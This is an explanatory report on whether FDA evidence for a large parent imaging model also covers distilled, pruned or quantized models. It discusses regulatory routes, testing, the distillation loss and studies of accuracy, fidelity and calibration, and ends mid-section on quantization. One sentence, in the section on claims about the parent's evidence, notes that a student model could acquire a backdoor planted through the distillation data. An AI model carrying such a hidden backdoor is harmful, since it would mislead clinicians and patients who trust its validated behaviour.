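# Whether validating a parent model certifies distilled or compressed models in medical imaging

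## Parent models, compressed models and what a device authorization covers

Software that detects disease in medical images usually runs on a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on millions of numbers, called weights, set during training. Large networks tend to score somewhat better than small ones, but they need more memory, more electricity and better chips. Developers therefore often build a large network first and make a smaller one from it for hospitals to use. The large network is the parent model (research papers call it the teacher), and any smaller network made from it is a compressed model. In the United States, this detection software is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally reviews evidence about it before anyone may sell it. This raises the question of whether evidence about a parent model also counts as evidence about a compressed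 model made from it.

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer trains a parent model with 300 million weights to find lung nodules, collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and a few other abnormalities on chest X-rays. The model passes its clinical tests on radiographs from several hospitals. But many customers want to run the product on their reading-room workstations, which have no powerful graphics processor. So the manufacturer trains a student model, a tenth of the parent's size, to reproduce the parent's outputs, and ships the student. The intended use and the performance figures in the brochure stay the same. The manufacturer could make the switch before applying for authorization, and submit the parent's test results, or after the parent is on sale.

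Hospitals can now buy a chest X-ray product built from a foundation model, a large, broadly trained network that developers adapt to particular tasks. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reported that FDA had cleared the product, DeepHealth's Chest XRay. DeepHealth describes it as one of the first foundation-model products cleared to assist with chest X-rays. Hall does not say whether DeepHealth compressed the model, and it need not have, since a developer can adapt a foundation model and ship it at full size.

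### Why manufacturers compress imaging models, and how

Part of the reason is privacy. Nguyen and Hy (2026) point out in *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging*, a review of small imaging models, that privacy law makes it hard to send scans to a company's servers. Removing the patient's name is not always enough, because researchers using face recognition have matched MRI scans to the people in them with up to 83 percent accuracy. A chest X-ray shows no face, but it is still patient data. Hardware is the other large reason. Many rural hospitals, and many hospitals in poorer countries, lack high-end graphics processors, and some lack steady power or a fast connection. Large models also cost more to run, wherever they are hosted. Speed matters most in robot-assisted surgery and bedside ultrasound, where a delay of a few hundred milliseconds can do harm. A radiologist opening a chest film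 can probably wait a second, so in the invented case the workstation's hardware and the privacy rules matter more than speed.

Manufacturers have three main ways to shrink a model. In distillation, the developer trains a new, smaller network, called the student, on the parent's output probabilities, often together with the true labels. If the parent gives a radiograph a 0.85 probability of pneumothorax, training pushes the student toward 0.85 on that image, whereas ordinary training would push it toward a plain yes. The student has its own weights and may have a quite different architecture. Nguyen and Hy cite students whose diagnostic accuracy stayed within 1 to 2 percent of their parents', but warn that a student also inherits its parent's systematic biases.

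In pruning, the developer removes weights, or whole units, that contribute little to the parent model's output. Quantization keeps the network's structure but stores its numbers at lower precision, typically 8 bits each instead of 32, which would cut the invented parent from about 1.2 gigabytes to 300 megabytes. Nguyen and Hy report one early study in which 8-bit storage cut the running time of cancer-diagnosis models on portable devices by up to 97 percent. They also cite work in which 8-bit models kept accuracy above 80 percent, but that figure is hard to interpret without the accuracy before compression.

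A developer can combine the methods by distilling the chest X-ray parent to 30 million weights and then quantizing the result, which shrinks the file to about 30 megabytes, one fortieth of the original. But a model with fewer weights is not always faster. On an iPhone 12, one network with 2.3 million weights took 7.3 milliseconds per image while another with 3.5 million took 0.9, because speed also depends on memory traffic and on which operations the chip's software handles well. A manufacturer designing for a particular workstation may therefore choose a student that differs from the parent in design as well as size.

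### How a manufacturer tests an imaging model

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025), guidance on authorizing a device together with a list of its planned future changes, distinguishes three sets of data. Developers use training data to set the model's weights and tuning data to choose among a few trained candidates, such as two designs. They use test data, which they never show the algorithm during training, to estimate the finished model's performance. Test data should be independent of the other two sets and should generally come from several sites that did not supply training or tuning data.

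Machine-learning papers often call the tuning set the "validation set", but FDA uses "validation" differently. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still not final by July 2026, defines validation as objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. The draft took that definition from the quality regulation then in force. In February 2026, FDA replaced most of that regulation with an international standard, ISO 13485, whose requirements it considers substantially similar overall. An engineer who reports that the student model matches the parent "on the validation set" may therefore be describing a tuning step, which is not validation in FDA's sense.

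Testing a model means comparing its output with a reference standard, FDA's term for the best available determination of each patient's true condition. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in radiology images, lists possible sources for this standard, including biopsy, a laboratory test, follow-up imaging and the judgment of reviewing clinicians. All of these take time and money, and a panel of clinicians can disagree. FDA asks manufacturers to describe the uncertainty in the standard they choose.

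The basic measures come from counting how often the model's results match the reference standard. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumothorax. If the parent model flags 90 of those 100, its sensitivity is 90 percent. If it leaves 828 of the other 900 unflagged, its specificity is 92 percent. Both figures depend on the threshold the manufacturer sets, because the model produces a score and flags an image only if the score is high enough. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so it is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

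A compressed model can have the same AUC as its parent but miss cases the parent would catch. If a student model ranks every image in the parent's order but gives each one a lower score, the two AUCs are equal. But if the manufacturer keeps the parent's threshold, some collapsed lungs that the parent would have flagged can fall below it. FDA's 2022 guidance recommends an ROC-based measure for the main analysis, along with sensitivity and specificity to show performance at the point where a clinician would act.

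In a standalone test, the manufacturer compares the software's output directly with the reference standard. In a reader study, radiologists interpret the same kind of cases with and without the software, and the result is the difference in their performance. When the same readers interpret the same cases twice, FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they do not remember the images. According to the 2025 draft, reader studies typically serve as the main evidence for imaging software that assists a clinician's decision.

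If the evidence for the parent model in the invented case includes a reader study, part of that evidence concerns how radiologists respond to the parent's marks. FDA's 2022 guidance lists the number, size and shape of marks among the factors that can affect clinicians' performance. A student model with nearly the same sensitivity might put more false marks on the film, and the parent's reader study would not show how radiologists respond to them. FDA does not discuss student models here; this conclusion comes from applying its list to the invented case.

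Reusing the parent's test images for the student would avoid the need to collect new ones, but FDA worries that repeated use can tune an algorithm to a test set, even unintentionally. The agency encourages newly acquired, independent cases when an algorithm is new or has been trained since the last test, and a distilled student meets both conditions. FDA does allow for reuse under certain controls: drawing cases at random from a growing database, limiting how often each case is used, and keeping the images and detailed results from the algorithm's developers. A manufacturer that protected its test set in these ways when it tested the parent may therefore be able to reuse some of it. Reuse would be harder to justify if its engineers had studied the parent's failures on that set before building the student.

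### The routes to market and what "substantial equivalence" means

FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and a device's class largely determines its route to market. A 510(k) submission shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, which FDA calls the predicate. A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for Class III devices and requires clinical evidence. FDA calls a favorable outcome on any of these routes an "authorization." The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorized AI devices, most of them cleared through 510(k). The chest X-ray product would therefore most likely take that route.

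"Substantially equivalent" is a legal finding about two devices, not a measure of how closely two networks' outputs match. FDA bases it on the devices' intended uses, technological characteristics and performance testing results. In the 2025 draft, FDA says it can find an AI device substantially equivalent to a device with no AI if, among other conditions, the intended use is the same and the AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The older device may therefore have no neural network outputs to compare.

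Even if a student gave the same answer as its parent on 99 percent of radiographs, that agreement alone would not make the two devices substantially equivalent, because FDA bases that finding on the whole submission. If the parent was never legally marketed, it cannot be the predicate. The manufacturer would have to compare the student with another product, perhaps a competitor's, and the parent would appear in the submission only in the description of how the student was developed.

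An authorization covers a device as it stood at one point in time. The Congressional Research Service describes the whole US scheme as resting on the expectation that a device will stay largely unchanged in use, which fits hardware such as a scanner table better than software. FDA does expect some differences between the model a manufacturer tests and the model it sells. The 2025 draft asks manufacturers to report any differences between the tested and released versions and assess how they might affect safety and effectiveness. FDA says the purpose is to keep testing objective by making sure nobody adjusted the model after looking at the test results. In the invented case, the draft would recommend that the manufacturer disclose that it tested a parent and shipped a student. That recommendation is nonbinding, and it does not specify what kind of assessment would be good enough for a difference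 that large.

A recent petition to FDA relied on a broader version of this idea, that one clearance should count toward a company's later products. In October 2025, the firm Rubrum Advising asked the agency to partially exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. A manufacturer with one clearance would not have needed another for later products of the same classification. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, noted that this would also admit entirely new products, including ones with novel architectures. FDA refused on April 1, 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. In a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, it added that a past clearance may not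 show that a manufacturer is proficient even in the methods behind the cleared device. The case is only partly analogous to compression, because Rubrum wanted FDA to rely on a company's record. The maker of a student model points instead to a direct technical link between two networks, which the refusal does not address.

### Two claims about the parent's evidence

People who want to rely on that link could be making either of two claims. The first is that the parent's evidence covers the student without a new test, because the student learned to reproduce a model that passed. This would hold only if compression preserved every clinically important behavior and the student acquired nothing that the parent lacked, whether by accident or through a backdoor someone planted using the distillation data.

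The second, more modest claim is that the student needs testing, but only against its parent. Such a test can't detect errors that the two models share. The manufacturer runs both models on a large batch of radiographs and computes the agreement rate, the share of cases on which they give the same answer. If both models miss a collapsed lung, the case counts as agreement, because the test doesn't compare their answers with the patient's true condition. Unlike the first claim, this one does rest on measurements of the network that the hospital will use. The test is also practical, since any archive of suitable images will do and nobody has to establish which patients had a collapsed lung. It might take a night, whereas assembling a reference standard can take months.

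Each claim can also be about science or about law, and the answers may differ. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) distinguish the technical description of a change to a trained model from its regulatory consequence. They say that whether a change calls for a new submission depends on intended purpose, risk, clinical impact and regulatory pathway. A manufacturer might therefore not need to file a new FDA submission for its student model and still have no good evidence that the model works.

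## What distillation, pruning and quantization change in a model

Evidence from validating a parent model can apply to a compressed model only to the extent that compression preserves the parent's behavior. Quantization and pruning start from the parent's weights, whereas distillation trains a new network. All three can produce a small model with nearly the parent's average accuracy, but the reasons to expect it to behave like the parent on a particular image differ by method.

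### What the distillation loss measures

During distillation, the developer runs both models on the same image and adjusts the student's weights to lower a number called the loss. For one image, the usual loss is:

L = (1 − λ) · H(y, q) + λτ² · KL(p_τ ‖ q_τ)

Here y is the true label and q is the list of probabilities the student outputs for the possible answers. H(y, q), the cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the student gives to the true answer. It is zero if that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the parent's, p. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the parent's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the parent's probability to the student's. The sum is zero only if the two lists are identical.

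The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the parent counts relative to the label, as in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025). Other papers apply the weight to the label instead, so a reported weight of 0.3 can mean that the label counts more or that the parent does.

The temperature τ softens both outputs, as the subscripts on p and q indicate. A network computes a raw score for each answer, then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Dividing the raw scores by a τ above 1 before this conversion flattens the probabilities without changing their order, while τ = 1 leaves them unchanged. Softening also weakens the training signal by a factor of roughly τ², so the formula multiplies by τ² to compensate.

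Suppose the invented chest X-ray product had to choose one of three labels for a film whose true label is pneumothorax. The parent's raw scores for pneumothorax, nodule and neither are 4, 2 and 0, and a half-trained student's scores are 3, 0 and 1.

| | Pneumothorax | Nodule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, τ = 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Student, τ = 1 | 0.844 | 0.042 | 0.114 |
| Parent, τ = 4 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
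| Student, τ = 4 | 0.481 | 0.227 | 0.292 |

The cross-entropy is 0.170 at either temperature, because it uses the unsoftened output. The KL divergence is 0.112 at τ = 1. At τ = 4 it falls to 0.035, but multiplying by 16 brings the distillation term to 0.563. With λ at 0.5, the total loss is 0.141 at τ = 1 and 0.367 at τ = 4. The two models nearly agree about pneumothorax. They differ mainly about the unlikely answers, where the parent rates a nodule as more likely than a clear film and the student rates it as less likely. This mismatch adds about five times as much to the loss at τ = 4 as at τ = 1. Developers use the parent's probabilities because the label contains no information about how the unlikely answers compare.

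The developer averages this loss over the images in the distillation set, and no other image affects it. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that a match on the outputs and images a developer compared cannot establish a match on anything else. If the manufacturer distills on 200,000 upright films from three hospitals, two students could reach the same loss on those films and still differ on bedside films, where the patient is lying down and a collapsed lung looks different. Even within the set, a low average loss can include large errors on a few images. Similarly, some language-model students keep their parents' task performance but become less truthful. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, suggest this may happen because the distillation text contains few examples that test truthfulness.

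The obvious remedy is to distill on more images, which need no labeling because the parent supplies the answers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested this on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories. Adding synthetic images raised the agreement rate on new photographs, but it stayed below 80 percent, and the student matched its parent less well on the images used for distillation. In a related test, adding noise or unrelated images made students worse on every measure.

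### Pruning and quantization start from the parent's weights

To prune a model, a developer scores its parts by importance, deletes the lowest-scoring ones, retrains what is left, and usually repeats this several times. The simplest score is the size of each weight. Deleting single weights leaves irregular gaps that do not make the model faster on ordinary chips, so developers who want speed usually delete whole filters, which are groups of weights that together respond to one visual pattern.

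In *OrdPrune-KD*, Yan, Liang and Xia (2026) pruned a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most advanced form). They scored each filter by its estimated contribution to recognizing each grade, then raised the scores of filters that mattered much more for one grade than for the next, since those help separate neighboring grades. They pruned in five rounds, retraining the network between them. Retraining also changes the weights that survive pruning, so after five rounds a pruned model may have few weights at the values the parent had when it was validated.

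The share of weights a developer removes is a poor guide to how much a model's performance drops. Yan and colleagues measured performance with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the model's grades with clinicians' grades and penalizes each error by the square of its distance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Removing about three quarters of the weights lowered kappa from 0.903 to 0.873 on APTOS 2019, from 0.736 to 0.665 on IDRiD, and from 0.802 to 0.356 on Messidor-2, all public collections of retinal photographs. The results are not fully comparable because the APTOS images had a higher resolution. When the team removed 90 percent of the weights on Messidor-2, sensitivity for the two most severe grades fell from 97 percent to 3 percent, even with retraining.

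Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. The developer divides the range of a layer's weights into evenly spaced levels, 256 of them for 8-bit storage, and rounds each weight to the nearest level. If the weights run from −1 to 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes no weight by more than about 0.004. If a few stray weights stretch the range to run from −10 to 10, the rounding errors can be ten times as large. Developers often round the signals passing between layers as well, setting the range by running sample images through the model. If an image from an unfamiliar scanner produces stronger signals than any sample did, the quantized model cuts them off at the top of the range. Many 8-bit models need no retraining. Where rounding reduces accuracy too much, the developer can train the model further while simulating the rounding, which changes the weights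 again.

A quantized copy usually stays closer to its parent than a student with a new architecture does, and an experiment by Stanton and colleagues helps explain why. They gave a student the same architecture as its parent and started its training from a blend of the parent's finished weights and random ones. When the parent's weights made up a quarter or less of the blend, the student reached a different solution and often disagreed with its parent. At 37.5 percent, it reached the parent's solution, and agreement rose to nearly 100 percent. Starting from the parent's untrained weights gave no benefit. A quantized copy starts with the parent's finished weights, changed only by rounding, whereas a student with a new architecture cannot use those weights directly. Stanton and colleagues did not test quantization, so applying their result to quantized models is an inference, which becomes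 weaker as the rounding gets coarser.

Many networks rescale their internal signals using running averages collected from images during training. Stanton and colleagues found that two networks with the same weights could make different predictions if these averages differed. A manufacturer that converts such a model for new hardware therefore has to carry over the averages as well as the weights.

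### Accuracy and fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match its parent's, while accuracy compares a model's outputs with the truth. Two models that are each right on 90 of 100 films can disagree on as many as 20, because their errors may fall on different films. The usual measures of fidelity are the agreement rate and the average KL divergence. The agreement rate counts the film in the worked example as a match because both models choose pneumothorax, but the KL divergence also reflects their different second choices.

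In 2021, Stanton and colleagues showed that a good student is often not a faithful copy of its parent, contrary to a common assumption at the time. They gave students the same architecture as their parent, so lack of capacity could not explain the differences. On handwritten digits, with plenty of distillation images, agreement exceeded 99 percent, but on CIFAR-100 one such student agreed with its parent on only about 77 percent of new photographs. When the parent was a group of five networks, the best training method reached 86 percent agreement, and students taught to imitate a different parent often agreed with the original one nearly as well. Some students were more accurate than their parents, which is possible only if the copying partly fails.

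An earlier study found that closer copying did not always bring better accuracy, but *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) varied how much of the parent's training data the student received and found that the gain from distillation rose with fidelity. Fidelity still always fell short of 100 percent. The gain was also far larger when data were scarce. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy from 35 to 61 percent with a tenth of the data, but by only about two points with all of it. The scarce-data result may apply well to foundation-model parents in medicine, which have often seen many more images than the student will. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between fidelity and performance, so how much the copying itself matters remains open.

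Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 models in the largest of these studies, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. As controls for the distilled students, they used networks trained without the parent and networks distilled from a fake parent that gave every answer the same probability. On Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs, an independently trained network disagreed with the parent on 15.3 percent of test images and a distilled student on 15.1 percent, so distillation transferred hardly anything. On several benchmarks, the fake parent produced the most accurate students. High accuracy after distillation therefore does not show that the student learned much from its parent.

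Transfer was stronger when the researchers varied the parent's training images more heavily, which made the parent fit its training labels less closely. The student then disagreed with the parent 13.6 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for the control. But much of the new agreement was on images the parent got wrong, where agreement rose by about 12 percentage points, far more than on images it got right. Some of this difference probably arises because two competent networks already agree on most of the easy images and have little room to agree more. The result is still a problem for a parent-only check, because such a check counts every shared mistake as a success.

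### How well imaging students keep their parents' average accuracy

Published imaging studies mostly report accuracy, even when they use the word fidelity. Lan, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *From Performance to Practice*, distilled nnU-Net, a widely used network for outlining anatomical structures, into students with a half or a quarter as many channels per layer, which reduced the number of weights from 102 million to 26 million and 6 million. They trained on 1,104 brain MRI scans from four public collections, with outlines drawn by software, and tested on 101 scans from a separate collection, with outlines corrected by people. Their main measure was the Dice score, which is 100 when a model's outline matches the reference outline exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap.

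The parent's Dice score was 81.65. The half-scale student scored 79.48 without distillation and 81.30 with it, and the quarter-scale student scored 78.92 and 80.58. Lan and colleagues describe the half-scale student as preserving 99.6 percent of "segmentation fidelity" and the quarter-scale student as recovering 60.8 percent of the lost performance. Using a different measure for each student exaggerates the contrast between them. With distillation, the half-scale student kept 99.6 percent of the parent's Dice score and the quarter-scale student kept 98.7 percent. Distillation recovered about 84 percent of the loss from shrinking at half scale and 61 percent at quarter scale. Neither measure compares the student's outlines with the parent's, so neither is fidelity in the sense used here.

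Without a graphics processor, the quarter-scale student cut the time per scan from 83 seconds to 27. For a hospital that has no such processor, that speedup may well be worth losing about one Dice point. However, Lan and colleagues report no repeat training runs, and the 101 test subjects were healthy. They also tried the method on 30 abdominal CT scans, with only 6 held out. The half-scale student kept 98 percent of the parent's average Dice score, but its score for the gallbladder dropped from 73.8 to 61.9. With six scans, one or two bad outlines could account for much of that drop, but the result does show that an average can hide a large loss in one organ.

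The paper also argues that distillation minimizes re-validation in regulated settings because the surrounding software stays unchanged, but its experiments do not test this. A hospital can switch to the student model without changing its other systems, but all the weights that produce the outline are new.

In diabetic retinopathy, two 2026 studies report students that scored higher than their parents. In *Knowledge Distillation Across Teacher Architectures for Compact Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, Manisa, Priya and Hossain (2026) distilled three parents separately into the same small network of 1.5 million weights and tested every model on 366 APTOS photographs. One parent, a ResNet-50, had a kappa of 0.879, and its best student reached 0.909. Manisa and colleagues warn against reading such results as students surpassing their parents' real ability. Their results support this caution, because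 the same small network trained on labels alone averaged 0.880, so this parent was no better than a small model trained without one. That average covers three runs with different random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. The three runs ranged from 0.855 to 0.895, a wider spread than the student's 0.030 lead over its parent.

They also trained each parent only once, ran 18 of their 24 student settings with a single seed, and chose the best settings by test score, which tends to overstate how well those settings perform. Their result for another parent, a Swin Transformer with 27.5 million weights, is more reliable. Its student had one eighteenth of the weights and matched the parent's score of 0.902, averaged over three seeds. All six repeated runs with this parent scored higher than every run of the undistilled network. The study used no photographs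 from outside APTOS, and because the collection has no patient identifiers, they could not rule out that the same patient appears in both the training and test sets.

Yan and colleagues repeated every run with five seeds. Their distilled student had 77 percent fewer weights than its parent. On 366 APTOS test images, it had a higher kappa (0.919 against 0.903) but a lower average AUC (0.884 against 0.905). Kappa depends on the thresholds that separate one grade from the next, which the team tuned for each model on a separate set of images. The parent also produced a single severity number, while the student produced five probabilities. The student may therefore have scored a higher kappa because its thresholds were better placed, while ranking the images slightly worse.

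The same student design scored below its parent on 524 Messidor-2 images (0.778 against 0.802) and on 134 IDRiD images (0.681 against 0.736). A different student, lightly pruned and then distilled, scored higher than the parent on IDRiD, at 0.759. On APTOS, that kind of student scored 0.915 in the main results but 0.889 in the paper's breakdown of its method, and only the higher figure exceeds the parent's score. Yan and colleagues trained and tested within each collection, so they have no external test either. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a student can match its parent's average performance on images like those used in training, but they are weak evidence that a student can exceed it.

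### Calibration, thresholds and other scanners

Average accuracy tends to carry over when compression is moderate and the new images resemble the old ones, but calibration may not. A model is well calibrated if, among the films to which it gives a 70 percent chance of pneumonia, about 70 percent do show pneumonia. The common measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Wang lists calibration among the properties that do not automatically transfer to a student model.

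Neo (2026), in *Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection*, measured calibration in children's chest X-rays, using five seeds and a public benchmark with a fixed test set of 624 images. The parent had 11 million weights and the student about 61,000, a 184-fold reduction and a much larger one than in the other imaging studies. The parent's calibration error was 0.089. The small network's was 0.038 when trained on labels alone and 0.073 when distilled, so distillation moved the student toward its parent's poorer calibration. To correct the scores, Neo had to soften those of the parent and the distilled student, which were overconfident, and sharpen those of the undistilled network, which was underconfident.

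A student can apparently inherit its parent's poor calibration, as well as lose its good calibration. Stanton and colleagues found that when the parent was a group of networks, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, although not always the most accurate. Kim and colleagues compared 17 parents on CIFAR-100 and found that a parent's calibration error predicted its student's accuracy better than the parent's own accuracy did. They recommend correcting the parent's confidence before distillation by dividing its raw scores by a temperature, which doesn't change the ranking of answers and takes almost no computation.

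Temperature scaling does change the scores, though, so the parent's old threshold may no longer fit. Neo fitted an average temperature of 1.46 to his parent model, which lowers a pneumonia score of 0.85 to 0.77. That would fall below a threshold of 0.80. Distillation can cause a similar shift unintentionally. At a threshold of 0.5, Neo's parent model detected 99.7 percent of pneumonia cases and his distilled student 93.2 percent, so the parent would miss about 3 of every 1,000 children with pneumonia and the student about 68.

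Setting a new threshold for the student can restore its sensitivity, but it will produce more false positives than the parent if it also ranks films less well. When Neo chose each model's threshold to catch at least 95 percent of cases, the parent's specificity was 91 percent and the distilled student's was 55 percent, so out of 1,000 healthy children the parent would flag about 86 and the student about 445. The distilled student kept about 79 percent of the parent's AUC advantage over random scores, which have an AUC of 0.5. The paper's summary gives a higher figure for the small network, about 90 percent, because it compares the full AUCs. Distillation gave no consistent improvement over training on labels alone, which Neo thinks may be specific to this benchmark and this very small student.

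Performance on other scanners is the hardest thing to infer from the parent's tests, because the parent's own performance may drop there. Neo ran the same models on two outside collections. One came from the same children's hospital in Guangzhou as the training images, and AUC there fell by only about 0.02 for both the parent and the distilled student. The other was 1,000 films from an RSNA competition, mostly of adults and made on different equipment. This test is harsher than an ordinary move between hospitals, because Neo had balanced the films to contain equal numbers with and without pneumonia, and the benchmark's training images had at one point been reduced to a very low resolution. The parent's AUC fell from 0.974 to 0.746 and the distilled student's from 0.876 to 0.672. The gap between them narrowed slightly because the parent lost more.

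## Which patients and findings lose most from compression

A compressed model can nearly match its parent's average score and still be much worse for a few patients. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented chest X-ray product tests both models on 10,000 films, 20 of which show pneumomediastinum, air that has leaked into the space between the lungs. The parent detects 16 of the 20 and the student detects 4, and the two do equally well on every other film. Sensitivity for pneumomediastinum falls from 80 percent to 20, but accuracy over the whole test set falls by only 0.12 percentage points. Retraining the same network with a different random seed can easily change accuracy by more than that.

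### Why the loss is uneven

Training minimizes the average loss, and 20 films in 10,000 have little influence on an average. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, worked out what this means for a small group when a developer removes weights. They proved that pruning raises a group's average loss by at most

G · d + ½ · C · d² + a remainder of order d³

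Here d is the size of the change in the weights, which grows as the developer prunes more. G is the slope of the group's loss at the parent's weights, and C is the largest curvature of that loss. The value of d is the same for every group, but G and C differ between groups.

G tends to be larger for small groups. Training stops when the slope of the overall loss is about zero, and that slope is an average of the groups' slopes, weighted by group size. If one group supplies 90 percent of the images and another 10 percent, the two slopes cancel only if the small group's is nine times as steep. The weights therefore settle close to the best setting for the large group, while the small group's loss still has a steeper slope, so a change in the weights can raise it quickly.

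C tends to be larger for groups with many uncertain predictions. For a yes-or-no classifier, Tran and colleagues' bound on C includes p(1 − p), where p is the model's output. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so an image near the decision boundary can count about 25 times as much as one the model is sure about. Films with faint or unusual abnormalities probably lie near that boundary more often than most.

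The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, not an estimate of it. Its remainder is negligible only when d is small, which is doubtful after 90 percent of the weights are removed. Still, the theory fitted an experiment by Tran and colleagues on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. As they pruned a network that classified ethnicity, its accuracy held steady or rose for white faces, 42 percent of the images, and dropped steeply for the smallest group, 7 percent. That group had low accuracy before pruning too, so the experiment does not separate the effect of group size from that of difficulty. The same reasoning should apply to quantization, since the formula depends only on how far the weights move, and 8-bit rounding moves them very little. It cannot apply to a student with a new architecture, which shares no weights with its parent.

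A smaller network may also lack the capacity for rare patterns. *Prune Responsibly* (Paganini, 2020) analyzed 120,906 pruned models trained on small images such as digits and clothing. Classes with fewer or more complex training images lost more accuracy, even after adjusting for each class's accuracy before pruning. In one case, removing 98.6 percent of the weights from a network that reads handwritten digits reduced its accuracy from about 97 to 78 percent. Accuracy fell about equally for three groups of writers, but for one writer it fell from 100 to 48 percent, partly because of steeply tilted handwriting. Checking accuracy by age and sex could similarly miss patients whose scans are unusual for some other reason, such as a curved spine.

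### Early evidence from face photographs

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Blond women made up 14 percent of the training images and blond men 0.85 percent. Removing 95 percent of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 percent, but the false positive rate rose by about half among men and by 6 percent among women.

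Hooker and colleagues emphasize that contrast, but their other figures are more mixed. The men's false positive rate started very low and rose from 0.9 to about 1.4 percent. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The share of blond people the network missed rose more among women, from 19 to 27 percent, than among men, from 63 to 68 percent. Age made a clearer difference among men, with total errors rising by 49 percent for older men and 8 percent for younger ones. Which group loses most can therefore depend on the kind of error, and for a diagnostic device a missed disease and a false alarm have very different consequences.

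They also devised a way to find affected images without records of the subjects' age or sex. They trained 30 uncompressed networks and 30 compressed ones, took each set's majority answer for every image, and selected the images where the two majorities differed. These were mostly hard images, which the uncompressed networks got right only about half the time, and a disproportionate number had underrepresented attributes. Even 8-bit storage changed the majority answer on about 400 images. It lowered average accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the changes probably included nearly as many corrections as new mistakes. A manufacturer could use the method to choose which films to send to a radiologist, but like any comparison with the parent, it misses errors that both models make.

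### Rare findings on chest X-rays

The closest medical counterpart, and the study most directly relevant to the invented product, is *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* by Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023). They used two public collections of chest X-rays, one of 112,120 images with 20 possible labels and one of 257,018 with 19. The most common label had more than 70,000 training images and the rarest fewer than 100. For each collection they trained 30 networks, then set the smallest weights to zero in steps of 5 percent, up to 95 percent.

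They scored the models by average precision, which summarizes, across all thresholds, the share of flagged films that really have the finding. Unlike average precision, AUC can look good for a rare finding even when most flagged films are false alarms. Mean average precision across the labels did not fall significantly until they had removed 65 percent of the weights for one collection and 60 percent for the other, and beyond that it fell steeply.

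Performance on rare findings fell earlier and further. For each label, Holste and colleagues recorded the first pruning level at which average precision had dropped by a fifth. The rank correlation between that level and the label's frequency in training was 0.61 in the smaller collection and 0.93 in the larger, where 1 means that performance fell exactly in order of rarity. With 95 percent of the weights removed, the correlation between frequency and remaining performance was 0.75 in both. Frequency was not the only influence. Pneumomediastinum is much rarer than emphysema, but the two often appear on the same film, and pruning affected them much more similarly than their frequencies alone would predict.

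They then adapted Hooker and colleagues' method and selected the 5 percent of films on which the original and heavily pruned networks ranked the possible findings most differently. The five rarest labels were 3 to 15 times as common on the selected films as on the rest, and films with four or more findings were 3.2 times as common. Six radiologists reviewed 240 films, half of them from the selected group. The paper's abstract reports that the radiologists perceived the selected films as harder to diagnose, lower in quality and less reliably labeled, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

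Holste and colleagues provide good evidence, from large medical data sets, that simple pruning harms rare findings first. But they tested only one architecture and one method, which removes the smallest weights after training. A developer who retrains between rounds of pruning would probably lose less performance, but retraining may not be enough. It did not restore the performance of the retinal network that Yan and colleagues pruned by 90 percent.

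### Bit budgets and skin images

The best medical evidence on quantization comes from dermatology. *FairQuant* (Woergaard and Selvan, 2026) compared groups by skin type in Fitzpatrick17k, a dataset of 16,577 clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions. It also compared groups by recorded sex (female, male or unknown) in ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 close-up images in nine diagnostic categories.

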